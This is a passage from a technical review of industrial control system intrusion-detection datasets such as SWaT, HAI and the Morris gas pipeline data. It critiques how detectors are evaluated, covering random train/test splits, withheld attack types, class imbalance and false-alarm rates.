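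Two language models produced the scores behind that ranking by reading descriptions of the datasets and answering five yes-or-no questions about each technique. Three of the questions concern the protocol, the type of environment and the recorded features, so a dataset can earn points for a technique without containing any attack like it. CIC-IDS2017, a recording from an office network with no industrial protocols, averaged 0.55. The scores are a reasonable guide to breadth, but they have little bearing on how a detector would perform in a grid.

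### Real equipment, half an hour at a time

Two of Sherlock's makers, Bader and Serror, also worked on a newer dataset that is smaller in scale but uses real hardware. In *Data4Cyber*, Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) object that Sherlock doesn't include real solar and battery equipment or the different ways manufacturers use Modbus. Their laboratory has a 36 kVA solar inverter, a 15 kVA battery system and two controllable 20 kW loads, connected by several hundred metres of cable. A controller sets when the battery charges, based on solar supply, local demand and the electricity price.

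The dataset consists of one normal run and six runs with attacks, each about 30 minutes long. Process readings and packets line up second by second. The attacks altered the solar output or the battery's charging, or falsified measurements or the electricity price. The price attack resembles the problem of legitimate switching, because the controller reacts correctly to a false price and the battery's behaviour may look normal.

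Sen and colleagues tested twelve detectors, seven of which had trained only on the normal run. Two of those seven detected every second of every attack and reached an F1 of 83%. They also raised false alarms in 64% of the normal seconds. The dataset has 4,998 normal seconds, so 64% is about 3,199. A half-hour training run has 1,800 seconds, which leaves 3,198 normal seconds in the other six runs:

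$$4{,}998 - 1{,}800 = 3{,}198$$

The match suggests that both detectors raised no alarms during the half-hour recording they were trained on and raised one in practically every second of the rest, having learned to recognise only that recording. Sen and colleagues describe the two as close to a constant alarm, and the count shows that on new data the alarm was effectively constant.

Their F1 looks respectable because attacks make up 60% of the dataset, five times SWaT's share. A detector that raised an alarm every second would score 75%. GeCo, which learns how the process variables depend on each other, scored only 65%, but it would be far more useful to an operator because it found 52% of the attack seconds and raised false alarms in 11% of the normal ones.

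An 11% false-alarm rate is still too high for daily use. If attacks made up 1% of the time instead of 60%, fewer than one in 20 of the seconds GeCo flagged would be part of an attack. More normal data might lower the rate, since half an hour is too short to cover changes between day and night, in the weather or between seasons. Sen and colleagues deliberately kept the runs short so they could trace each effect to its cause, and they list longer recordings with daily and seasonal variation as future work.

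They also say they chose one representative run of the solar attack for their overall scores, which implies that they ran it more than once. Separate results for each run would show how much a detector's performance varies when the attack stays the same.

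## The Morris gas pipeline data: repeated attacks and detectors that miss new ones

SWaT and most of the other datasets described so far contain each attack only once. The gas pipeline data that Thomas Morris's group at Mississippi State University released in 2015 contain the same attacks many times, with variations, so they are well suited to testing whether a supervised detector can learn something about attacks in general. In two experiments on these data, detectors with near-perfect scores recognised mainly the attacks they had trained on.

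### A pipeline in a university laboratory

*Industrial Control System Traffic Data Sets for Intrusion Detection Research* (Morris and Gao, 2014) describes a small airtight pipe with a compressor, a pressure sensor and a relief valve. A controller holds the air pressure at a set point, using the same kind of formula as HAI's control loops. It either leaves the valve open and switches the compressor on and off, or leaves the compressor running and opens and closes the valve.

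The version most researchers use comes from a master's thesis, Turnipseed (2015), in *A New SCADA Dataset for Intrusion Detection System Research*. The compressor could not run without a break, so Turnipseed's software ran it for seven minutes and then let it cool for twenty:

$$\frac{7}{7+20} \approx 25.9\%$$

The pipeline therefore stood idle for about three-quarters of the time, and the data contain less normal operation than the number of rows suggests.

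The devices exchange Modbus messages over a serial cable, and each row of the dataset is one message. It has 17 columns of data, such as the device address, the controller's settings, the measured pressure and the function code, which is the number that specifies whether a device should read, write or do something else. Three more columns label whether the message is part of an attack and, if so, which of seven categories and 35 types the attack belongs to. Many cells are empty because commands don't include a pressure reading and replies don't include a set point.

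| Category | Types | Target or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive false readings | 4 | random or impossible pressure values |
| Complex false readings | 7 | false values that imitate plausible behaviour |
| State commands | 5 | change the pump, the valve or the control mode |
| Parameter commands | 12 | change the set point or the controller's settings |
| Function-code commands | 3 | disrupt a device or clear its memory |
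| Denial of service | 1 | overload a device with invalid messages |
| Reconnaissance | 3 | find out which devices and functions exist |

The dataset contains 274,628 packets, of which 214,580 are normal and 60,048 (21.9%) belong to attacks. Lamberts and colleagues give 214,580 as the total, which would raise the share of attacks to 28%. Turnipseed counts one row fewer than the usual total.

### Giveaway values in the first version

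The first version of Morris and Gao's data had 28 attacks, on the pipeline and on a small water tank. In the pipeline data, the set point was always 20 psi (pounds per square inch) during normal operation. The only other values, 70, 80 and 90 psi, appeared only in attacks. A detector could catch these attacks by raising an alarm whenever the set point wasn't 20 psi. At a real plant, the same rule would raise a false alarm each time an operator changed the set point.

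Thornton, Hsu and Mudd set out to test machine learning on the data and found several patterns like this one. Morris warns about them on his download page, *ics data sets*, and promises a replacement.

For the replacement, Turnipseed wrote a script that played the operator and moved the pipeline through many normal settings. The attacks ran in random order, with values that varied from run to run, and the schedule was meant to run each type equally often. The thesis doesn't give the number of runs.

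Turnipseed then compared four standard classifiers on the old and new data. The accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, fell from 98.5% to 80.4%. That is only about two points better than never raising an alarm, which would be right for 78.1% of the packets. The accuracy of PART, which learns rules, fell from 99.3% to 94.1%. A random decision tree still reached 99.7%, so either some giveaway patterns remain or the tree was trained on packets very similar to those in the test.

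PART's results also show how the packet labels can understate detection. PART found only 48.3% of the denial-of-service packets because it flagged the invalid commands but not the replies to them, which are also labelled as attacks. If half of these packets are commands and PART flagged only those, it found about 97% of the commands. That is close to Turnipseed's estimate of more than 98%, although Turnipseed based the estimate on PART's precision of 99.6%, which doesn't measure missed attacks.

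The old 2014 version is still in use. *Contrastive-KAN* (2025) proposes a detector for cases where labelled data are scarce and tests it on that version. A paper that reports a score on "the gas pipeline dataset" therefore needs to give the dataset's year.

The dataset lacks a recording of normal operation, and neither the script nor the random order made up for this. A researcher who wants to train an anomaly detector can delete the attack packets, but the remaining packets come from between attacks. If an attack has just raised the pressure, the next normal reply may report the raised value, and the detector learns it as normal. The deletions also leave gaps, which matter to any detector that reads packets as a sequence. These problems are one reason researchers have mostly used the dataset for supervised detectors.

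### Why a random split mixes training and test data

Most of those detectors have been tested on a random split, with 80% of the packets for training and 20% for testing. Suppose one run of an attack produces $n$ similar packets, and one of them lands in the test part. Each of the others has a 20% chance of landing there too, so the probability that none of them is in the training part is about

$$0.2^{\,n-1}$$

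For a run of six packets, this chance is one in 3,125, so the detector has almost certainly trained on a packet from the same run, often one with nearly the same values.

Repeating an attack doesn't help if the train/test split ignores the runs, because packets from every run end up in both sets. The dataset averages about 1,700 attack packets per type, so each type is also well represented in training.

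Researchers could exclude whole types of attack, or whole runs, from the training data taken from the pipeline dataset. Excluding runs would take some work because the labels identify the type of attack but not the run, so researchers would have to reconstruct the runs from the order and timestamps of the packets.

Kampourakis and colleagues describe random splitting of such data as a recurring weakness in the literature, and only seven of the 18 reviews they examined dealt fully with how studies divide their data. How much random splitting inflates the scores depends on the data and the metric. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of internet-connected devices, reports a recall of 93.7% with a random split and 79.7% when no recording was split between training and testing. The average F1 was about 88% both times, so comparing F1 scores alone would not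 have shown the difference.

A more drastic case comes from the solar and battery laboratory of Sen and colleagues. They trained five supervised detectors on process readings and kept neighbouring seconds out of the test. F1 ranged from 65% to 81%, which they contrast with "overly optimistic" scores on an interleaved split. Even the lower figures are flattering. The published precision, recall and false-alarm rates imply that attacks made up about 76% of the test data, so a permanent alarm would have reached

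$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.76}{1 + 0.76} \approx 86\%$$

All five detectors did worse than that. Four, including a random forest, raised alarms in a larger share of normal seconds than of attack seconds.

Keeping time blocks together is not always enough either. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) used data in which each class of event had its own recording, so a detector could score well by telling the recordings apart, however carefully the researchers split the data. The random order of the pipeline attacks makes this shortcut much less likely.

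### Withholding whole kinds of attack

*A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on attacks they hadn't been trained on. It used three detectors from *Machine Learning for Reliable Network Attack Detection in SCADA Systems* (Perez and colleagues), which had argued for machine learning because traditional detectors miss attacks absent from their databases.

The three detectors were a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees; a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between normal and attack packets; and a BLSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence of packets in both directions.

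Kus and colleagues divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. Before training, they moved every packet of one attack category from the other four parts to the test set, leaving normal packets and the other six categories for training. They repeated this for each category, and then for each of the 35 attack types.

Withholding the parameter commands cut the random forest's recall on that category from 97.8% to 2.2%. (The abstract gives 3.2% as the lowest figure, which fits better with the largest drop the paper reports, 94 points.) The BLSTM's recall on state commands fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Both models fell from above 90% to below 30% on state commands, parameter commands and denial of service. The SVM did 8 to 20 points better on these three categories.

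The models did less badly on the other categories. For the two kinds of false reading and for reconnaissance, recall mostly fell by 16 to 52 points, though the SVM's recall on reconnaissance fell by almost 70, to 28.4%. By contrast, the random forest found all of the function-code commands without having trained on any, and the BLSTM found 99.9%, but the SVM found only 54.1%.

Precision hardly changed in any of these tests, so a study that reported precision alone would have missed the failure.

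#### Where the remaining detections came from

A second experiment helps to explain the exceptions. Kus and colleagues trained each detector on normal packets and a single attack category, then measured how much of the other six categories it detected. The detectors usually found very little, but training on either kind of false reading helped them detect the other, and the same was true of function-code commands and reconnaissance.

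The random forest's recall on complex false readings was 55.0% when it was trained on naive false readings alone, and 55.8% in the first experiment, when it was trained on every category except complex false readings. The other five categories therefore added less than one percentage point. The forest learned something that the two kinds of false reading have in common, but apparently learned nothing from the other categories about attacks in general.

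The function-code and reconnaissance attacks overlap more obviously. Both use function codes that never occur in normal operation, so a detector that learns to flag such codes in one category will also flag them in the other.

Results for single types within a category are harder to interpret. Withholding one parameter attack from training often reduced detection only slightly, although withholding all twelve reduced it drastically. This may be because the twelve attacks in Turnipseed's list form six pairs. Both attacks in a pair change the same setting, one to a value within the normal range and the other to a value outside it, so a detector that has never seen one of them has usually still trained on its partner. Kus and colleagues found that training on one attack in a pair helped detectors recognise the other, while training on attacks that changed different settings mostly didn't help.

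It can also matter which partner attack was in the training data. Three of the naive false-reading attacks send random pressure values. Two of them include impossible values, such as a reading of about $7 \times 10^{31}$, while the third mostly stays within the normal range. When Kus and colleagues left the third out of training, all three detectors had trouble detecting it. But a random forest trained only on the third attack found many of the others. This makes sense for decision trees. If all false readings in training are enormous, a rule such as "alarm above 1,000" separates them perfectly, and the tree learns no further rules. Plausible readings require it to learn finer distinctions.

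#### What follows from the experiment

Kus and colleagues conclude that the three detectors mainly learn signatures of known attacks and don't model the normal behaviour of the plant. They believe machine learning can still become an effective defence, but they want researchers to test detectors on withheld attacks before claiming that they detect new ones.

I think the conclusion holds for the detectors tested, with a small exception. The random forest also caught two reconnaissance attacks with unfamiliar function codes when each was left out of training in turn, and Kus and colleagues accept this as a sign that it had learned something about normal traffic.

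The three detectors tested were all supervised and came from one earlier study, so the result doesn't extend to machine learning in general, despite the phrase "machine learning-based" in the paper's title. Kus and colleagues tried to include four other published detectors, but they could not get working code or reproduce the reported results by rebuilding them. The test also doesn't apply to anomaly detectors, which never train on attacks.

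The closest recent test uses office traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) withheld one attack family at a time from CIC-IDS2017. Three supervised detectors found practically all known attacks, but on average only 76%, 40% and 26% of the withheld ones. The best was again a random forest. When the test packets came from later in each recording instead of a random split, its detection of known attacks fell only from 100% to 99.5%, and its detection of withheld attacks fell to 70%. New kinds of attack were therefore a far bigger problem on that data than near-copies of training packets. The study supports the general finding of Kus and colleagues but doesn't replicate it on industrial data.

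### How many examples a supervised detector needs

Kus and colleagues removed whole kinds of attack, while Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, kept all the kinds but reduced the number of examples. They used the same pipeline data, with a random forest and an SVM modelled on the study by Perez and colleagues. They started with a single attack packet in the training data and kept adding more, without changing the number of normal packets.

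With all of the roughly 48,000 attack packets available for training, the random forest had a recall of 0.987 and a precision of 0.998. With 5,000, its recall was about 0.44, and it rose almost linearly as more were added. Both detectors needed more than 40,000 attack packets to score highly.

Recall rose by about nine percentage points per thousand packets over the first 5,000 packets, and by about 1.3 points per thousand over the remaining 43,000. Some attacks are evidently easy to learn. The random forest needed three examples to learn one that clears a device's memory, probably because the attack uses a function code that never occurs in normal operation. The SVM learned it much more slowly. A list of permitted codes would catch this attack without any training.

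For attack type 10, recall rose steadily as Wolsing and colleagues added examples. They say this attack manipulates sensor readings, but number 10 on Turnipseed's list changes a controller setting. Either attack alters a number that also appears in normal packets, so the function code doesn't reveal it.

Wolsing and colleagues take the steady rise as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the detector recognises only the precise misbehaviour it was trained on. Another possible explanation is that removing attack packets also changed the balance of the training data, from 22% attacks at the start to less than 3% when only 5,000 attack packets were left. Suppose the random forest cannot distinguish 100 attack packets from 40 normal ones. It will classify all such packets as attacks, because most of them are. If only a tenth of the attack packets remain, there are ten against 40, and it will classify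 them all as normal. Recall drops even though the detector recognises the pattern as well as before. This would also explain why precision stayed high, since a detector trained on few attacks raises an alarm only when a packet clearly resembles one.

Removing normal packets in the same proportion, or giving the remaining attack packets more weight, would distinguish between the two explanations. Overfitting is still plausible, given what Kus and colleagues found, but the two studies are not independent because they share three authors, the dataset and the original detectors.

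In another respect, the experiment made the detectors' task easier. The 5,000 packets were a random sample, about 140 for each type of attack if spread evenly, and probably came from many runs. A plant operator with 5,000 attack packets would more likely have them from a few incidents. Whatever caused the drop, it is therefore hard to dispute Wolsing and colleagues' practical conclusion that supervised detectors need an unrealistic number of attack examples.

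### Whether repetition helps

The evidence suggests fairly strongly that repeating attacks doesn't make detectors generalise to new kinds of attack. The pipeline data contain many runs of almost every kind of attack, yet the random forest missed nearly all parameter commands when it had trained only on the other six categories. More runs of those six would probably not have changed that, because a detector can't learn which controller settings are suspicious from false pressure readings.

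Kus and colleagues varied the kinds of attack, and Wolsing and colleagues varied the number of packets, but neither experiment varied the number of runs, so the effect of repetition remains unmeasured. A direct test would train one detector on a single run of each attack, another on five runs and a third on twenty, with the same total number of attack packets. It would then score all three on unseen runs and, separately, on attack types withheld from training.

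I expect repetition to help a detector recognise unseen runs, provided that the runs differ. The pairs of parameter attacks and the random pressure readings both suggest that a detector benefits from seeing the same target attacked with different values. Twenty identical runs would add little to the training data, but they would help estimate a detection rate, which SWaT's single runs don't allow.

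## What the datasets leave out: process or network data, early attack stages and full-scale operation

The table compares the best-known release of each of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Domain | Real or simulated | Variables | Duration | Attacks | Repetition | Process data | Network data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015) | water treatment | real | 51 | about 11 days | 36 (41 listed) | none | yes | yes, but rarely used |
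| WADI (2017) | water distribution | real | 123 | 16 days, about 11 after cleaning | 15 | none | yes | only from an attack-free run in 2023 |
| BATADAL | water distribution | simulated | 43 | 626 days, read hourly | 14 | six resemble an earlier one | yes | no |
| HAI (21.03) | boiler, turbine, water system | real machines, simulated power plants | 78 or 79 | about 15 days | 50 | some, number unknown | yes | no |
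| EPIC | power grid | real | readings from 11 devices | 4 hours | none in the main release | none | yes | yes |
| Sherlock (Basic) | power grid | simulated | readings from 32 terminal units | 12 hours of test data | 17 or 18 | four types in a single run | yes | yes |
| Gas pipeline (2015) | gas | real | 17 per message | 274,628 messages | 35 types | yes, number of runs unknown | only values inside messages | yes |

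Only the gas pipeline dataset contains many repeats of its attacks, and it comes from the smallest plant, a single pipe with a compressor and a valve. SWaT is the only dataset with both process and network data from a real plant under planned, documented attacks.

### What each kind of data cannot show

When a PLC sends a command to stop a tank's outlet pump, the command protects the pump if the tank is nearly empty but causes an overflow if the tank is nearly full and the inlet valve is open. The message has the same sender, receiver, length and function code in both cases, so a detector also needs the water level to tell the harmful command from the harmless one.

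A process-only detector, by contrast, misses attacks that have no physical effect. In SWaT's December 2019 release, malware on an engineering workstation stole stored plant data. Copying a file doesn't move a valve or change a water level, so no detector could find the theft in the sensor readings. As Lamberts and colleagues point out, the advantage of process data is that an attack with a physical effect shows up there regardless of how the attacker got in.

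Network data and process data overlap, because many network messages carry sensor readings. *A Process-Informed Approach to Network Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control System* (Pordelkhaki, 2025) shows a SWaT message next to the process row from the same second. The message gives the fourth-stage tank level as 848.1 mm, and the process row gives 848.3 mm. A network detector that decodes such messages therefore has access to some process data, one reading at a time.

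Most research uses either process data or network data, but not both. Among the papers that used public datasets, Lamberts and colleagues count 102 that tested on process data, 81 that tested on network data and 19 that tested on both. The process-data and network-data papers also seldom cite each other.

Even 19 is too high a count of the detectors that combined the two kinds of data, because it includes papers that tested on the network data of one plant and the process data of another. The survey's list of common dataset pairings includes ten papers that paired a power-system dataset, which counts as process data, with network data from the gas pipeline or the related water tank. Up to seven more paired the gas pipeline with SWaT or another process dataset. So at least ten of the 19 papers, and possibly 17, could have been counted without giving a detector both kinds of data from the same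 plant.

### Joining the two kinds of SWaT data

In *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, Berge and Li combined network and process data from the December 2019 release. Their recordings covered 3 hours and 45 minutes and came from three sources: a log of network connections, a log of industrial-protocol messages, and the process data. They trained several supervised detectors, including random forests and neural networks, on each source alone and on combinations.

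Recall improved with the combined data. Used alone, the industrial-protocol log gave the weakest results, which Berge and Li attribute to noise. They call their findings preliminary and publish recall only as histograms, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They added synthetic attack examples to some of the combined data but not to the baseline, so the data source is not the only difference between the two.

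Their second metric, weighted precision, reveals little about false alarms. It averages the precision of the attack class and the normal class according to how common each is. Suppose attacks make up 10% of the seconds, half of a detector's alarms are correct, and 99% of its silent seconds are normal:

$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 99\% \approx 94\%$$

A detector whose alarms are wrong half of the time would score 94%.

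Joining the process and network data also removed some of the evidence that network data are best at providing. SWaT's process data have one row a second, while a second of traffic contains many packets, so Berge and Li averaged the packets' numerical features and kept the most frequent value of the others. They dropped the network addresses because the most frequent address in each second would hide a single connection to an attacker's computer among hundreds of ordinary ones. They note that such a connection would be a far stronger sign of an attack than the most frequent address.

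Pordelkhaki avoided this loss by keeping every message separate and attaching the process row from the same second to it. The thesis uses the process data only in training, so the finished detector needs nothing but network traffic. One of its methods modifies the support vector machine. An ordinary SVM lets each training example $i$ violate the boundary between normal and attack by some amount $\xi_i$, and tries to keep the total small. The modified version, SVM+, calculates that amount from the process data $x_i^*$ that belong to the message:

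$$\xi_i = \langle w^*, x_i^* \rangle + b^*$$

The method learns the weights $w^*$ and the constant $b^*$ together with the boundary, so the process data help determine which messages are hard to classify, and the boundary has to bend less to fit them.

SVM+ improved F1 by 21.47% and precision by 49.19% over ordinary machine-learning models, but from a low base. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the ordinary models' precision was at most 67% if 49.19% is a relative improvement, or at most 51% if it is in percentage points. Half of Pordelkhaki's data consists of attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have 50% precision.

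The labels may explain part of this. SWaT's network data labels every message sent during an attack as "attack", including unrelated messages. Pordelkhaki's example message has this label but contains only the level of the fourth stage's tank. The matching process row shows the first tank's level at 864 mm and its inlet valve open, which fits the first attack in the file. That attack targeted the valve, three stages away from the tank in the message, so a detector given only this message has no sound basis for calling it an attack.

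Pordelkhaki used five attacks, each recorded once, and split the messages at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. The detector could therefore classify test messages correctly by memorising values from the same few minutes. The first attack lasted 15 minutes and produced 98,185 records, about 109 a second. After sampling, roughly 38 of these went into training for every second of the attack, so nearly every test message had training messages from the same second. The ordinary models used for comparison had the same advantage, so the results may still show that process data help. But neither set of scores shows how well a detector would work on a second run of the same attack or on a new attack.

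Other datasets contain both process and network data. Pordelkhaki lists a 2021 water-distribution dataset from a partly simulated testbed and BATADAL 2.0, a 2024 release that adds simulated network traffic. The thesis excluded simulated datasets because they often lack realistic timing and device behaviour.

### Attacks that begin in the office network

Attackers usually have to get into a control system before they can disrupt it. *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025) notes that the malware used against Ukraine's power grid in 2015 got in through flaws in outdated Microsoft Office documents. By the time the breakers opened, a detector monitoring the grid's measurements could only have confirmed the outage. The earlier evidence was in emails, office computers and connections between the office and control networks, none of which are recorded in the main dataset releases in the table.

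Kampourakis and colleagues tried to measure this gap in a review of 83 datasets. They divide an attack into two stages: intrusion and preparation in the office network, and the attack on the control system itself. The table gives their results for all 83 datasets and a count of the same entries for the 29 they list as strictly industrial.

| | All 83 datasets | 29 industrial datasets |
|---|---|---|
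| Include late-stage disruption | 71 (85.5%) | 26 (89.7%) |
| Cover only the second stage | 48 (57.8%) | 22 (75.9%) |
| Include attacks that cross from office to control networks | 7 (8.4%) | 3 (10.3%) |
| Come from real operation | 13 (15.7%) | 2 (6.9%) |

The second column matters because 42 of the 83 datasets cover general internet-of-things devices or office networks. Kampourakis and colleagues classify even KDD Cup 99, which simulates a military office network, as covering disruption of industrial equipment. Without such datasets, the remaining ones concentrate even more on late-stage attacks.

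The share of attacks that cross between networks is less reliable. SWaT is one of the three industrial datasets in that row, but its attack list does not support the coding. Every entry in the 2015 list names a target in the plant, such as a valve or level sensor, and none describes an intrusion through an office computer. According to Pordelkhaki, the attackers started inside the control network, at the communication link of the PLCs.

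The word "stage" may have caused a mix-up. Goh and colleagues call a SWaT attack "multi-stage" if it targets several of the plant's six treatment stages, such as water intake and ultrafiltration. The review's category covers any "cross-stage or multi-stage scenario", meaning stages of an intrusion. Alternatively, the coding may reflect the malware attacks of December 2019, but the review has a single entry for all SWaT releases.

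BATADAL, the second of the three, is a hydraulic simulation with no office network where an intrusion could begin. The review cites an earlier survey by Martins and colleagues that found no realistic attacks of this kind in its datasets, which included SWaT and BATADAL. The third, CyberCity, is a set of packet recordings for which the review lists no attack labels. If SWaT and BATADAL don't belong in this row, none of the 29 industrial datasets has a labelled attack that crosses from the office into the plant.

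The review codes EPIC as containing labelled attacks, but EPIC's eight main scenarios contain none. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh describe EPIC in their text as recorded under normal conditions, but their table lists falsified data and replayed messages among its attacks.

Kampourakis and colleagues warn that mistakes in the earlier reviews they worked from can cause errors like these in their own results. Those results also leave out datasets that the earlier reviews missed, including Sherlock. The percentages count a dataset used in hundreds of papers the same as one that nobody uses.

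The review also finds no evidence recorded at the field devices, meaning the sensors and actuators themselves. Yet SWaT's process data consist of sensor and actuator readings, and Berge and Li assign the same kind of data to the field-device level. The review probably doesn't count these readings because SWaT's historian records them only after they have passed through the PLCs. If someone falsifies a water-level reading on its way to a PLC, the historian stores the false value, and there is no second record of how much water was in the tank. Sherlock fills this gap by recording the true state of the grid, but only for a simulation.

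### What the attacks look like in the process data

Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the review, studied how attacks show up in process data. In *Between Zeros and Ones*, they object that binary labels put all attacks in one class, although a valve that slams shut needs an immediate response and a slowly drifting sensor may only need recalibration over several hours.

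They cut SWaT, WADI and HAI into overlapping windows of 60 rows and expressed each sensor's readings in standard deviations from its normal average. They then calculated five measures for each window. The table gives the median of each measure for normal windows, then for attack windows.

| Measure | Calculation | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | slope of a fitted line times its quality of fit, $\lvert m \rvert R^2$ | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.004 → 0.005 | 0.023 → 0.059 |
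| Spike | largest change between two rows | 0.216 → 0.032 | 0.116 → 0.140 | 1.732 → 2.150 |
| Oscillation | share of rows at which the direction changes | 0.363 → 0.454 | 0.119 → 0.119 | 0.644 → 0.631 |
| Repetition | highest correlation of the signal with itself 5 to 30 rows earlier | 0.906 → 0.795 | 0.938 → 0.938 | 0.945 → 0.948 |
| Switching | number of changes in an actuator's state | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

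Kampourakis and colleagues describe WADI's attacks as dominated by repetition, HAI's as strong in drift and oscillation, and SWaT's as stealthier, with frozen readings. They conclude that testing on a single dataset favours one kind of behaviour.

Much of the difference, however, comes from the plants. WADI's median repetition is 0.938 with or without an attack, and HAI's spikes are about 15 times as large as WADI's both during attacks and in normal operation. HAI's drift shows the effect of its attacks more clearly, rising from 0.023 in normal operation to 0.059 during attacks.

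Spikes in SWaT's attack windows are about one-seventh as large as those in its normal windows, probably because one 9.5-hour attack switched off a pump. That attack accounts for 63% of all attack seconds, so it supplies most of the attack windows and largely determines their median. SWaT's profile may therefore reflect this one long standstill more than the other 35 attacks.

The method can also overlook small attacks. For each measure, Kampourakis and colleagues take the 95th percentile across the plant's variables, so that one noisy sensor doesn't determine the result. With SWaT's 25 sensors, this discards the highest value. An attack that disturbed only one sensor would therefore leave the result unchanged, and 26 of SWaT's 36 attacks had a single target. This also helps explain why switching is zero almost everywhere, since a single valve that opens and closes repeatedly would not register.

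#### Why the lower score does not reveal missed attacks

Kampourakis and colleagues then labelled each attack window with its dominant behaviour and trained a random forest to predict the label. On SWaT, macro F1 was 85.44% when the task was only to separate attack from normal, and 37.84% when it included identifying the behaviour. Adding behaviour identification lowered macro F1 from 85.21% to 42.92% on WADI and from 76.67% to 58.01% on HAI.

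Kampourakis and colleagues explicitly warn against reading this as proof that ordinary scores hide failures. The second task is harder, and its labels come from a rule of thumb. A detector could raise an alarm in every attack window but misclassify each spike as a drift, so an operator would receive every alarm with the wrong description.

The metric also changes between the two tasks. Macro F1 calculates F1 separately for each of the $K$ classes and takes the plain average:

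$$\text{macro } F1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one. If the forest had an F1 of 95% on each of two common classes but only 10% on each of four rare ones, its macro F1 would be 38%, even if it classified the great majority of windows correctly.

SWaT does seem to have very uneven classes. Kampourakis and colleagues measure the variety of labels by their entropy, which is zero when all windows share one label and 1.79 when six labels are equally common. For SWaT and HAI it is about 0.33. A 90/10 split between two labels gives practically the same value:

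$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

Roughly nine in ten attack windows in these two datasets have the same label. This supports the complaint that each dataset concentrates on a narrow range of behaviour, but it weakens the claim that attacks within a dataset are diverse. It also means the forest was trained on few examples of the rarer behaviours.

The labels have been checked only lightly. Two of the researchers who designed the measures reviewed 60 windows without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with them in 59 cases. Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an independent validation. Scoring each behaviour separately would still usefully supplement F1, especially on SWaT, where one attack can dominate the average.

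### From a laboratory to a full-scale plant

None of the physical testbeds comes close to the size of a real utility. Even WADI has only 123 sensors and actuators, compared with thousands in the plants Tantawy has in mind.

Plant size affects the number of false alarms. Suppose a detector monitors each variable separately and raises one false alarm per variable every 100 days. SWaT's 51 variables would produce about one false alarm every two days, which operators could probably tolerate, but 5,000 variables would produce 50 a day. To keep the total at SWaT's level, the detector would need an error rate about 100 times lower for each variable, and an eleven-day recording is too short to demonstrate such a rate.

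A larger plant may also have more sensors that measure related quantities, so a false reading could be easier to spot. Detection performance might therefore improve or worsen with plant size, and results from small testbeds can't show which.

Laboratories may simplify a full-scale plant in ways other than using fewer sensors. Kampourakis and colleagues list message timing, operator behaviour, the mixture of old and new devices, background noise and maintenance among the things that may be simplified. For example, a contractor who connects a laptop for a day's maintenance produces unfamiliar traffic without any attack, and training data from a laboratory network probably contains nothing like it.

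Operational recordings would help with this. The review lists two among the strictly industrial datasets and two more among twelve datasets from industrial internet-of-things networks. It reports no attacks in any of the four, so researchers could use them to count false alarms but not to measure recall.

### Why the gaps persist

Researchers built testbeds because attacking a working plant is dangerous and its data is confidential, and the same two problems keep these gaps open. Yusof, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Signals and Symptoms* that a simulated attack on a real railway could stop a train and cause other fragile components to fail.

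A testbed avoids these risks, but recording the early stages of an attack makes it more expensive, because the testbed then needs an office network as well as a plant. It also needs staff, or software that imitates them, to produce ordinary emails, logins and file transfers. Without that traffic, a detector could score well by treating all activity on the office network as an attack.

Kampourakis and colleagues suggest inserting synthetic attacks into recordings from real plants. This has limits for process data because, as the earlier example of the two generators shows, changing one reading does not produce the changes that would follow in the rest of the plant. It is more promising for the early stages of an attack, since searching for devices on an office network has little or no effect on a water level. Companies would still have to release the recordings.

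#### A railway with an office

The railway dataset from Yusof and colleagues supplies some of the missing evidence of early attack stages. They built a cyber range, a simulated environment for security exercises, with ten trains on four tracks. The range has separate networks for the company's offices, the SCADA system and the controllers, and a fourth network that simulates the physical railway. Software imitates the daily work of train drivers, safety officers, administrators and other staff.

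The researchers studied reports of past incidents and designed two attack scenarios for a large international exercise. They recorded network traffic and saved the memory and disk contents of the affected computers. An investigator can use this material to trace an attack from the first compromised computer to its effect on the railway. None of the seven datasets in the table contains comparable data from inside attacked office computers.

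Two scenarios are too few to measure a detection rate, and the trains and controllers exist only in software. Yusof and colleagues mainly want to help analysts practise investigating attacks, and a detailed record of one incident is more useful for that than 50 brief ones. They describe collecting only network traffic and images of memory and disks, although Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list the dataset as also containing process data. Anyone who wants a time series of train speeds may have to reconstruct it from the messages in the traffic.

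#### Building several plants on one computer

Brown and colleagues argue that a detector developed on one control system may be biased towards that system's design. Their software, ICS-SimLab, addresses this by building simulated plants from configuration files that describe the devices, their connections and their control logic. Each device runs in a container, a lightweight separate environment that shares the computer's operating system, so a whole plant fits on one ordinary machine.

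Brown and colleagues provide three examples: a solar-powered smart grid, a factory that fills water bottles, and a system of intelligent electronic devices. They attacked all three and published the recorded network traffic. They call the parts that model the physical process "hardware-in-the-loop" modules, but these modules are software. HAI, by contrast, connects real controllers and machines to its simulator.

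The tool lets researchers vary one thing at a time. A team could run the same attack 25 times from different starting levels in the bottling plant. They could then add a second tank by editing a file, which isn't possible on SWaT's physical plant, and run the attack another 25 times. The first series would give a usable detection rate, and the second would show whether that rate depends on the plant's layout.

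However, all the plants would share the same software and the same simplified physics. A detector could learn a quirk of the simulated controllers, such as their response time, and recognise it in every plant built with the tool. Good results on ten ICS-SimLab plants would therefore be weaker evidence of generalisation than good results on two plants from different makers, at least one with real pipes and pumps.

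## What happens when detectors meet later periods or other plants

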